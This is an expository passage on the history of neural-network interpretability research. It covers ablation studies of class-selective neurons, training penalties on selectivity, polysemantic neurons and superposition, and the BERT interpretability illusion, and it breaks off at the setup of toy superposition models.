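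Morcos and colleagues stress that some directions are more important than others, and that their importance may well be predictable, just not from class selectivity. One known guide to importance is the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights, which engineers use to decide what to prune from a network. This sum had no correlation with selectivity in ResNet-50 and a negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network. Barrett and colleagues later named it as one of the best predictors of importance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) cites the 2018 study for its negative result on selectivity and tests whether the size of the weights predicts importance.

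### From a missing correlation to a warning

The measurements support only the claim that, in three image classifiers, a neuron's selectivity for one class is a poor predictor of how much the network's overall performance drops when that neuron alone is held at zero. Morcos and colleagues made two suggestions that go further.

Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective neurons may be harmful, for two reasons, neither of them strong. First, ablating the more selective neurons in the CIFAR-10 network tended to do less damage, but a neuron whose removal does little damage need not be harmful while it is there. Second, batch normalization reduced selectivity in networks that did better, but it also changes much else about training, so the drop in selectivity may be a side effect and not the reason for the improvement. There was also some evidence that selectivity helps, since Bau and colleagues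 had found that networks with more concept detectors did better at recognising human actions. Morcos and colleagues replied that those networks may simply be bigger and deeper, and said that further work was needed to settle whether selectivity helps or harms. Leavitt and Morcos tested this directly two years later by pushing selectivity up or down during training.

The other suggestion is that methods which study highly selective neurons, or compute the image that most activates a neuron, "may be misleading". The warning follows from the data if the aim is to find out what a network depends on, because selective neurons are a poor sample of the neurons that matter. But the data don't show that those methods are wrong about what the neurons respond to. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which appeared a few months later, accepts the finding for overall accuracy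 but disputes the warning.

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post on DeepMind's website by Morcos and Barrett (2018), made a bolder claim than the paper. It divided neurons into interpretable ones, such as "cat neurons" that are active only for pictures of cats, and confusing ones that respond to seemingly random pictures. It reported that cat neurons "may be more interpretable, but they're not more important". But the study ranked neurons by class selectivity, without anyone judging whether they were interpretable, and a neuron that responds to cats and trucks can rank as high as one that responds only to cats.

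The paper is more careful on this point, noting that the researchers measured class selectivity, not feature selectivity, so it is unclear whether the result holds for neurons or directions that respond to some other property of the input. The two kinds of selectivity can differ widely. A neuron that responds to vertical edges might be equally active for all ten classes and score close to 0, although a person could describe it in two words. A neuron that responds to wheels would be active for cars and trucks and score about 0.8, the same as the neuron for cats and trucks.

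The study therefore provides little evidence on whether neurons are opaque. It doesn't show how many neurons a person could interpret, and its results are compatible with most of them being interpretable. It does weaken the case for explaining a network by collecting its most selective neurons, because that collection would leave out much of what the network relies on. Researchers have since asked whether superposition explains this finding.

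The selectivity experiments also covered only single neurons, even though the paper's title refers to single directions. In the invented day-or-night network, neuron A scores 0.75 for brightness on the selectivity index and neuron B scores 0.6. The direction 2A − B averages 3 for bright photographs and 0 for dark ones, so it scores 1. The network's output depends only on this direction, and removing it makes the network output "night" every time. The most selective direction in that network is therefore also the most important, but ablating A and B in turn would not test it.

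## 2018–2023: What ablation does and does not show

Three of the researchers who had matched neurons to concepts in 2017 soon replied to Morcos and colleagues. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba repeated the ablations and got the same result for overall accuracy. But when they measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately, they found that single neurons mattered a good deal.

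### Damage to particular classes

They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They removed one neuron at a time by setting its weights to zero, and recorded how far accuracy fell overall and for each class. Every class has the same number of test pictures, so the overall fall is the average fall across classes.

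One neuron in the AlexNet trained on scenes responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50 points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs fell too. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points, although overall accuracy always fell by less than 1 point.

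Each scene class has only 200 test pictures, so the class that loses the most accuracy, out of 365, will show some loss by chance alone. As a control, the researchers rotated the activation space at random, as in the concept-matching experiments, and zeroed one rotated axis at a time. Chance inflates the worst-class loss just as much for these axes, but their losses were smaller than those for neurons. Zeroing a neuron also reduced overall accuracy more than zeroing a random direction, though the researchers had to magnify the scale a thousandfold to make the difference visible.

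Whether a neuron's selectivity predicts the damage from removing it depends on how damage is measured. In the scene network, removing more selective neurons did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-hit class. The researchers also fitted a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most, using each neuron's selectivity for every class. Trained on neurons from three copies of the network and tested on neurons from two others, it identified the worst-hit class 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Scores for how well a neuron matched labelled concepts worked about as well. What a neuron responds to is therefore evidence of how the network uses it, though the classifier was wrong more often than right.

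Removing several neurons at once has a larger effect. For each class, the researchers repeatedly removed the neuron in the last convolutional layer whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class. Accuracy on the class fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. Removing a neuron slightly improved accuracy on some classes, with no obvious connection to what the neuron responded to. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that the class that loses accuracy is not always the class the neuron responds to most strongly.

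However, averaging over classes can't fully explain the 2018 result. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is hard to overlook. Yet Morcos and colleagues found that selective neurons were dispensable there too, so either some of them must have been dispensable even for their own class, or other classes must have gained accuracy in compensation.

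When Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba trained a network with dropout, randomly switching off half of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer, accuracy fell by 2%. Removing any one neuron from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-affected class, and the layer had far fewer concept detectors. The researchers concluded that dropout spreads the information about each class across many neurons. In such a layer, other neurons can make up for the loss of one.

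### Redundant neurons

Suppose neurons C and D both output 1 for pictures with a dog and 0 for all others, and the next layer outputs "dog" whenever C + D is above 0.5.

| Neurons removed | C + D, dog | C + D, no dog | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 | none |
| C | 1 | 0 | none |
| D | 1 | 0 | none |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | every dog |

The network can't recognise any dogs if both neurons are removed, but an experimenter who removes neurons one at a time will record no damage for either, and may wrongly conclude that the network does not need its dog neurons. The result also depends on the next layer. If the threshold were 1.5, removing either neuron would make the network miss every dog, although C and D would respond exactly as before.

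Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found signs of this in trained networks. Some neurons mattered for most classes, others only for particular classes, and some not at all. In their MNIST network, removing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore argued that removing single neurons from a network with many more neurons than it needs can't show how importance relates to selectivity. They used cumulative ablation instead, but ranked the neurons, whereas Morcos and colleagues had removed them in random order. One ranking used mutual information, and another used a measure of selectivity based on how far a neuron's behaviour on one class departs from its usual behaviour. They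 removed neurons from the top or the bottom of the ranking and compared the damage with that of random removal. If the ranking tracks importance, removing from the top should do more damage than random removal, and removing from the bottom less.

One study trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and averaged results over 50 networks for each setting, or 35 for CIFAR-10. When all neurons in an MNIST network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random, and much more in networks trained with dropout. This agrees with the 2018 finding that informative neurons seem less important. But when each layer was ranked separately, the relationship mostly reversed. In ReLU networks, removing a layer's most informative or most selective neurons generally did more damage than removing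 random ones.

Both results can hold at once, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. In an invented example, three neurons in an early layer carry 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits of information about the class, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5, 6 and 7 points respectively. Three neurons in a late layer carry 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. Within each layer, more informative neurons are more important, but across all six, the three most informative neurons are the least important. In the MNIST networks, the neurons with little information about the class were mostly in the first hidden layer, which computes general features that the second layer combines. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons in the pooled ranking therefore removed most of the first layer.

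The fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 500 neurons, was highly redundant. The researchers had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons before the network could no longer classify anything, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. In the layer before it, only about 70 of 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing all the others changed almost nothing.

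Amjad and colleagues also describe the opposite of redundancy. Suppose the correct class, out of two, depends on whether two on-off neurons agree. Each neuron is on half the time in either class, so on its own it gives no information about the class and scores 0 on any measure of selectivity. Together, the two neurons determine the class completely. Removing either one would leave the network unable to tell the classes apart, so ablation would detect a neuron that the selectivity measures miss.

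Pooling the layers can't be the whole explanation for the 2018 result, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and found no such positive relationship. Their CIFAR-10 network and ResNet-50 were convolutional, whereas Amjad and colleagues used only fully connected networks. The reversal was also weak in networks with batch normalization, or with sigmoid activations instead of ReLU.

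A later experiment suggests that each side was right about some layers. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed neurons cumulatively from ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 has four successive modules of several layers each. Removing the most selective neurons first did less damage than removing neurons in random order in the first three modules, but more damage in the last.

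### Orientation and grammar

Neurons can be selective for features other than class. Jumpei Ukita's *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (2018) studied how strongly neurons prefer edges at one angle. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the study found that this selectivity was associated with better generalisation, and that removing strongly selective neurons reduced accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones. Amjad and colleagues add that the difference came from the shallow layers, and that removing neurons from deep layers had little overall effect.

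This is consistent with the 2018 study, because edge detectors have little class selectivity and are the kind of early neuron whose removal Morcos and colleagues found so damaging. Together, the two results suggest that some of the "unselective" neurons in early layers are quite easy to describe.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) found a similar split in language models. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, they studied LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. They trained a classifier to predict linguistic properties from the activations and ranked the neurons by the weight the classifier put on them. According to Amjad and colleagues, some properties were concentrated in a few neurons, while others were spread across many. Removing a fixed share of the top-ranked neurons harmed the tagging of parts of speech and word meanings more than removing the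 same share of low-ranked ones. As in the class-by-class measurements in the scene networks, the researchers measured the damage on the kind of task that the neurons seemed to specialise in.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested the best-known selective neuron in a language model, the sentiment neuron of Radford and colleagues, and found that removing it had little effect on the model's ability to tell positive from negative text. The other neurons evidently carried enough information to make the distinction. The sentiment neuron may still contribute when it is present, just as neuron C does even though D can replace it.

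### Training against class selectivity

Ablation has another limitation, whatever the ranking or group size. It removes a neuron from a finished network whose other weights were trained with that neuron present. The damage shows how much that network depends on the neuron, but not whether training had to produce such a neuron or whether a network without any such neurons would have done just as well.

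To answer that question, one has to change the training. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos did this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −Σ *y*ₙ log *ŷ*ₙ − *αμ*

The first part is the usual loss for a classifier, summed over the classes *n*, where *y*ₙ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*ₙ is the probability that the network assigns to class *n*. This part shrinks as the probability of the correct class rises. In the second part, *μ* is the network's average class selectivity index, averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers so that wide layers do not dominate. The researchers set *α*. When *α* is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity, while a positive *α* makes training increase it.

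Suppose *α* is −1, the usual loss is 1.50 and the average selectivity is 0.35. The total is 1.50 + 0.35 = 1.85. A less selective network with a usual loss of 1.55 and an average selectivity of 0.22 has a lower total, 1.77, so training would push toward it even though it is slightly worse at the task. The output layer is exempt because its neurons have to be selective for their classes.

They trained three convolutional networks: ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They ran every setting 20 times from different random starts.

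| Network | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6 times (0.35 to 0.22) | up from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | 3 times (to 0.12) | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | about 2.5 times | none |
| ResNet20 | about 20 times | down about 2 points |
| VGG16 | 5 times | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 10 times | down about 1 point |

Increasing selectivity hurt all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest positive *α* tested lowered accuracy significantly, and at *α* = 5 accuracy was about 25%. In ResNet20, many neurons stopped responding to any input when *α* was large, which could have explained the loss of accuracy. But accuracy still collapsed when the researchers replaced ReLU with a variant that prevents this.

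The penalty applies only to individual neurons, so training could satisfy it by rotating the selective directions off the neuron axes, where the next layer could still use them. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by searching each layer for the rotation that made its axes as selective as possible. The highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity across directions in general. In the last two convolutional layers, though, it hardly changed, so these layers could still contain directions that were highly selective for a class even when their neurons had become less selective.

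These results are limited evidence that selectivity is harmful. Reducing it improved accuracy in only one of the three networks, and most of the benefit came from the early layers. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the last three layers, ResNet18 gained less than half a point and ResNet20 got worse. According to Ranadive and colleagues, a follow-up study by Leavitt and Morcos also found that more selective networks were better at withstanding adversarial attacks (inputs deliberately altered to fool a network), while less selective ones coped better with ordinary corruptions of the input. The 2020 experiments do establish that image classifiers learn more class selectivity than they need.

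These results don't show whether neurons are readable, because the penalty acts only on class selectivity. An edge detector can have low class selectivity and still be easy to describe.

### Class-selective neurons in early training

If networks need so little class selectivity, it is odd that they learn so much of it. Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, looked for the reason by measuring the selectivity of every neuron in ResNet-50 after each of 90 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, after about a fifth of the pictures. In the first three modules it then fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level, but in the last module it stayed high.

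Removing the most selective neurons from the first and third modules did more damage in the early epochs than in the later ones. The trend was less clear in the second module. Removing random neurons did about the same damage throughout training, and always more than removing the selective ones. So the selective neurons in these modules mattered more early on but were never the most important.

The researchers then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules, with *α* at −20. This was much stronger than the penalty that had damaged the 2020 networks when applied throughout training. When they applied it from the start, accuracy suffered and did not recover in 60 epochs. When they switched it on after the first epoch or later, the network did almost as well as without it. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that networks need selective neurons at the beginning of training,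 and that those in the early modules of a trained network are mostly left over from that time.

They suggest this happens because the network at first behaves almost like a linear model and its layers represent the pictures in similar ways. The last layers may then use class information from the early layers as a crude shortcut, which the network later replaces with something better. Measurements of similarity between layers fit this account, but the researchers present it as speculation and say the mechanism still has to be found.

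The results could simply mean that any strong interference in the first epoch is harmful. Pushing selectivity up in the early epochs also lowered accuracy, and the researchers did not compare the penalty with an equally strong one on some unrelated property. A penalty with *α* at −1 made little difference even when applied from the start. A network that had the penalty for only the first four epochs recovered by about the twentieth. The evidence comes from ResNets on ImageNet, so it may not hold for other designs or for language. Still, the experiment shows that a neuron may matter for how a network learns but matter little once it has learned, which ablating a finished network can't show.

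### The call for falsifiable claims

In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that much interpretability research relies on untested intuitions. In the case of single neurons, they warn, people may assume that a striking picture is typical of a neuron, that the neuron is typical of the network, and that it is responsible for a distinct part of the task. Their other example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly led to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that many methods for making these maps produced nearly the same map after all the network's weights were reset to random values, so the maps could hardly have explained what the network had learned.

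They asked researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, to replace inspection by eye with measurements, to compare striking examples with a baseline, and to test on people any method meant to help people. They illustrated this by improving a claim about neurons in steps. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to refute. The prediction that such neurons exist can be refuted, but finding them would show little, because they might not be important. A better hypothesis is that removing them will lower test accuracy.

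An ablation test is strongest when it specifies the feature and the inputs. For example, if a network needs single neurons selective for curves to reach its best accuracy, removing those neurons should lower its accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective ones should lower it more. If the network relies more on selectivity spread across neurons, removing curve-selective directions that don't line up with any neuron should lower accuracy more than removing the neurons.

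This test is still an ablation, so redundancy could spoil it. If a layer has several copies of a curve neuron, removing one will do little harm to accuracy on round objects, even if the network relies heavily on detecting curves. Leavitt and Morcos also acknowledge that ablating single neurons can't show whether a network has to learn selective neurons at all.

The class-by-class ablations of 2018 hold up well by this standard. Removing the most selective neurons did the most damage to accuracy on particular classes, which is close to what the first half of the strong hypothesis predicts. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study by David Bau and colleagues as an example of good practice. Bau and colleagues found sets of neurons in an image generator and showed that changing their activations controlled whether windows or people appeared. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural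 Network* extended the method a year later and reported that the rest of the scene adapts when objects are added or removed in this way.

By the end of 2020, both sides accepted that class selectivity is a poor guide to how much a neuron matters for overall accuracy, and that removing a selective neuron can still seriously reduce accuracy on particular classes. Leavitt and Morcos thought that class selectivity in single neurons might be a "red herring" and wanted more work on patterns across neurons, while Bau and his colleagues went on studying individual neurons and small sets of them. No one had yet compared selective neurons with equally selective directions that don't line up with single neurons, which could have settled the disagreement. Researchers would first have needed a way to find the directions that carry a feature.

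## 2016–2021: Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs

Besides ablating neurons, researchers tried to describe what each one responds to, using two kinds of evidence. The first was the neuron's top examples, the existing inputs that activate it most strongly, as in the 2013 experiment with random directions. The second was new images made by activation maximization. Starting from random noise, a program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats this many times. Without constraints, this produces speckled patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't resemble anything recognizable, so researchers add penalties that favour natural-looking images.

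The images that most activate a neuron can mislead because some things often appear together. If a neuron responds to grass, its top photographs may all show cows. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out in *Feature Visualization* that an optimised image helps to separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. But in 2009 Erhan and colleagues found that optimising from different random images mostly led to the same result, so if a neuron responds to two kinds of thing, optimisation may reveal only one.

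### Several pictures for one neuron

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune dealt with this by sorting images before optimising. They began with neurons in the last layer of a version of AlexNet, where each neuron stands for one class. For the class "bell pepper", they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs and recorded the 4,096 activations each produced in the layer below. They reduced each photograph's activations to 50 numbers and then to a point on a two-dimensional map, where photographs with similar activations lie close together. They divided the map into ten clusters and averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each. They then started the optimisation from these blurry averages instead of random noise.

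The resulting pictures included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The pictures for the grocery-store neuron showed rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported a similar neuron in the human brain, which responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry in costume and to her written name.

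Class neurons have to respond to such varied photographs because the labels put them all in one class. Hidden neurons have no labels, so for each one the researchers took the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most and grouped them into clusters. In the first two layers, the clusters produced similar pictures. From the third layer on, the pictures differed, at first in colour and angle and in later layers in the kind of object. The picture for one neuron in a fully connected layer looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated that neuron most also included whales and sharks.

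The researchers suggested calling it a "something underwater" neuron, but they weren't sure. Their clusters might have been too coarse to separate the turtles from the divers, or the neuron might really combine several concepts, perhaps because the network uses it to recognise many classes. They tried two other visualisation methods, but neither settled the question.

*Feature Visualization* took a simpler approach, optimising several images at once and penalising them for resembling one another. The researchers compared images by how strongly each pair of feature maps responded in the same places. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, ordinary optimisation produced the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The varied images showed that the neuron responded mainly to fur, and the photographs that activated it most included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another neuron responded to many kinds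 of ball. Because the penalty can also introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, the researchers checked the images against photographs.

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), one word was enough to describe the fur neuron or the ball neuron. But a neuron in a later layer responded to cats, foxes and cars, and the paper concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Random directions were no obvious replacement, because although they were often interpretable in the researchers' experience, neurons were interpretable more often.

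### Polysemantic neurons and the car detector

Three years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called such neurons polysemantic. They returned to the same neuron in the same network and described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The optimised images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so they ruled out a subtle property common to all three.

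Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs make it hard to follow a computation from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can examine them separately.

Olah and colleagues also found an example of how a polysemantic neuron forms. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by combining positive input from wheel detectors at the bottom of the image region it covers and from window detectors at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal across several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, and has no neuron for cars alone. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. The mixing can't be due to a failure to tell cars from dogs, since the network had already separated them.

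Their explanation was that sharing saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. In a made-up layer, for example, neurons P, Q and R detect terriers, beagles and poodles, and a car activates all three at half strength. The next layer computes P + Q + R − 1 as its car signal and P − Q − R as its terrier signal, and applies ReLU to both.

| Picture | P | Q | R | Car signal | Terrier signal |
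|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| beagle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| terrier and car | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| terrier and beagle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three neurons can represent four things if each picture shows only one of them. A picture of a terrier next to a car produces only half the usual terrier signal. A terrier next to a beagle is worse, because the network wrongly detects a car and misses the terrier. Someone who studies only neuron P will find that it responds to both terriers and cars, which are unrelated.

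The real example is weaker evidence than the invented one, because nobody counted the features in that layer. A network can spread a car signal over several neurons without having more features than neurons. The layer with neurons A and B, for instance, spread two features over two neurons. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that features at right angles to one another still produce polysemantic neurons if they are rotated away from the neuron axes. They therefore define superposition by the directions of the features and whether the features can be read back, without reference to neurons.

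### Concessions and predictions in *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, that the weights connect features into circuits a person can follow, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If the first two claims are right, neither the features nor the computation is opaque. The researchers acknowledged that some single neurons, the polysemantic ones, are opaque, but after thousands of hours of studying neurons they still thought the typical neuron was understandable.

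They called all three claims speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They acknowledged that researchers were divided over whether meaningful features exist. They listed the sceptics' arguments that networks rely mostly on texture, that seemingly readable neurons may be misunderstood, and that meaningful features matter less than uninterpretable ones. The last argument goes further than the 2018 ablation results support. They added that many sceptical papers were more careful than people thought.

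They also acknowledged gaps in their evidence, even for their strongest example, neurons that detect curves. They had seven arguments for this example. For instance, the neurons respond to drawn curves as expected, and a set of weights written by hand from their understanding of the neurons behaved much like the originals. But they could not rule out that some rare other input also activates these neurons. They had only "anecdotal" evidence that different networks learn similar features, from a few simple features such as curve detectors that turned up in several image classifiers. Everything they had studied in depth came from one vision model.

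Their predictions were easier to test than most earlier claims about neurons, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. If the third claim held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. They also hoped to get rid of polysemantic neurons, either by training networks that don't have them or by "unfolding" a trained network into pure features, the approach later taken in dictionary learning.

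### One concept, several concepts or no pattern

A neuron that responds to visibly different inputs may still detect a single concept. Olah and colleagues found a dog-head neuron that responds to heads facing either way. The network's weights show that the preceding layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then combine them. "Multifaceted" describes this neuron well, but their glossary uses the word more broadly for any neuron that responds to several different cases, including polysemantic neurons.

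The cat-and-car neuron responds to several concepts that have no evident connection. The underwater neuron is harder to classify, because turtles, divers, whales and sharks could count as one concept, "underwater", or as four separate ones. Pictures alone can't settle this, but it might help to check whether later layers use the neuron to detect water or combine it with other neurons to detect turtles.

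A person who sees no pattern in a neuron's responses may have missed one. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by neurons that turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps detect an object's edge against a blurred background. A person can also miss a pattern because it mixes many concepts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, imagine a direction that mixes ten concepts in a dataset where each sentence expresses only one. Its top ten sentences might each express a different concept, and a reader would find nothing in common.

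### The illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi and colleagues set out to describe neurons in BERT, and their first results were encouraging. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of particular songs. But among sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most strongly to ones that began with a date and described historical events. In a collection of novels, it responded most strongly to sentences about characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase.

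They tested how common this was using 624,712 sentences from four collections. For 25 neurons and 33 random directions, they took the top ten sentences from a collection and asked two annotators to look for a common pattern. As a baseline, they mixed in 29 sets of ten sentences picked at random, without telling the annotators which sets were which.

| Sentences shown | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
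|---|---|---|
| top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| ten random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were real in that top sentences had far more in common than random ones. But random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did, as in the 2013 image experiment, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

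The comparison with random directions is weak evidence against neurons, because the "neurons" in it were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, not neurons in the strict sense. There was little reason to expect these coordinates to beat random directions. The lesson about top examples doesn't depend on this distinction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes of the illusion. The first is that each of the four collections covers only a small part of the language. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The most extreme sentences in a given direction therefore come from a different region in each collection.

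Second, sentences that lie close together in the space tend to be about similar things. A direction's top sentences may therefore share a pattern because they are near each other, even if sentences elsewhere don't fit the pattern better the further they lie along that direction. To test this, the researchers scored how closely the distances among a direction's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are so low that they give the explanation little support.

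The third cause is the annotators. One of them found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25.

They still found some evidence that directions in BERT have meaning. They divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four. Many of the words that changed most consistently were common ones such as "can", "is" and "she", which would be hard to pick out by reading the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly.

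A pattern in the top examples is therefore only a hypothesis about the neuron, and the researchers recommend testing it on several datasets. This also makes it harder to show that a neuron is polysemantic. Neuron 221 might encode three concepts, or something else that none of the three lists reveals. The case for the cat-and-car neuron is stronger because optimised images, which don't depend on what a dataset happens to contain, matched the top photographs.

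### Earlier ideas of superposition

In 2017 *Feature Visualization* described the field as having almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions. By then, researchers working on word embeddings had a method that could find some. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied words such as "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They argued that a word's embedding is approximately a weighted sum of the embeddings its senses would have if each sense were a separate word:

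*v*(tie) ≈ *α*₁*v*(tie, clothing) + *α*₂*v*(tie, match) + …

They called this linear superposition. Under their model of how text is produced, each sense's weight is the share of the word's uses that have that sense. If three quarters of the uses of "tie" were about clothing, the clothing sense would get a weight of 0.75.

To test the formula on words whose senses they knew exactly, they picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with a single pseudoword, and trained embeddings for the pseudowords. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained and predicted embeddings was about 0.9, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

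Recovering the senses from the embedding is harder, because one vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by requiring all words to share one limited list of directions, with at most five directions per word. They used a technique called sparse coding to find both the list and the weights that reproduced the embeddings as closely as possible. They chose a list of about 2,000 directions in a space of 300 dimensions. For "tie", the method found one direction near "trousers" and "blouse", another near "scoreline" and "goalless", and a third near "wires" and "cables". It also found a direction near "soprano" and "baritone" by mistake, and the last one or two directions for a word were often wrong in this way.

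These are senses of words in an embedding, which has no neurons. Gabriel Goh, who later worked on *Zoom In*, applied the idea to the activations of deeper networks in a 2016 blog post, *Decoding The Thought Vector*. He proposed that the individual numbers in an activation vector mean nothing on their own, and that the vector is a sum of a few directions, which he called atoms. If each input uses only a few atoms, they can be recovered even when there are many more atoms than numbers in the vector. Goh used dictionary learning to find them. His proposal is close to the theory that Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022.

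In a network that compresses and redraws pictures of faces, Goh found atoms for head angle, facial hair, lighting and expression. In a network that writes captions, the atoms helped explain errors. One caption mentioned computer equipment but left out some Lego figures in the picture. The activations contained an atom for keyboards and another for skateboarders, which Goh took to be the figures. He inferred that the part of the network that writes the sentence had dropped what it couldn't combine.

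Goh named the atoms himself after looking at pictures, with no random directions for comparison, so the warning from BERT applies to his results too. One atom seemed to count objects up to four but also turned airplanes into knives, and he could not explain why. He left open whether networks really represent their inputs as sums of a few atoms or whether this is only an approximation, and whether the structure comes from the data or from the network's design. He thought explaining how training produces this structure would be harder still.

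## 2022: Superposition in toy models

Nobody could check Goh's proposal against a trained network, because nobody knew which features such a network used. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, avoided this problem by choosing the features themselves. They generated artificial data from those features, trained very small networks on it, and looked at where each feature's arrow ended up in activation space.

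### The model and its loss

They imagined a large network with a separate neuron for every feature, and asked whether a smaller layer could hold the same information. Each training example is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one per feature. Feature *i* is active with probability *p*, in which case *x*ᵢ is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise *x*ᵢ is 0. When *p* is small, the features are sparse.

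The network compresses *x* into a list *h* of only *m* numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The matrix *W* has one column for each feature. Feature *i* adds its column *W*ᵢ, scaled by *x*ᵢ, to the hidden layer *h*. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ measures how far *h* extends in the direction of each column. The bias *b* then adds a constant to each result before the ReLU.

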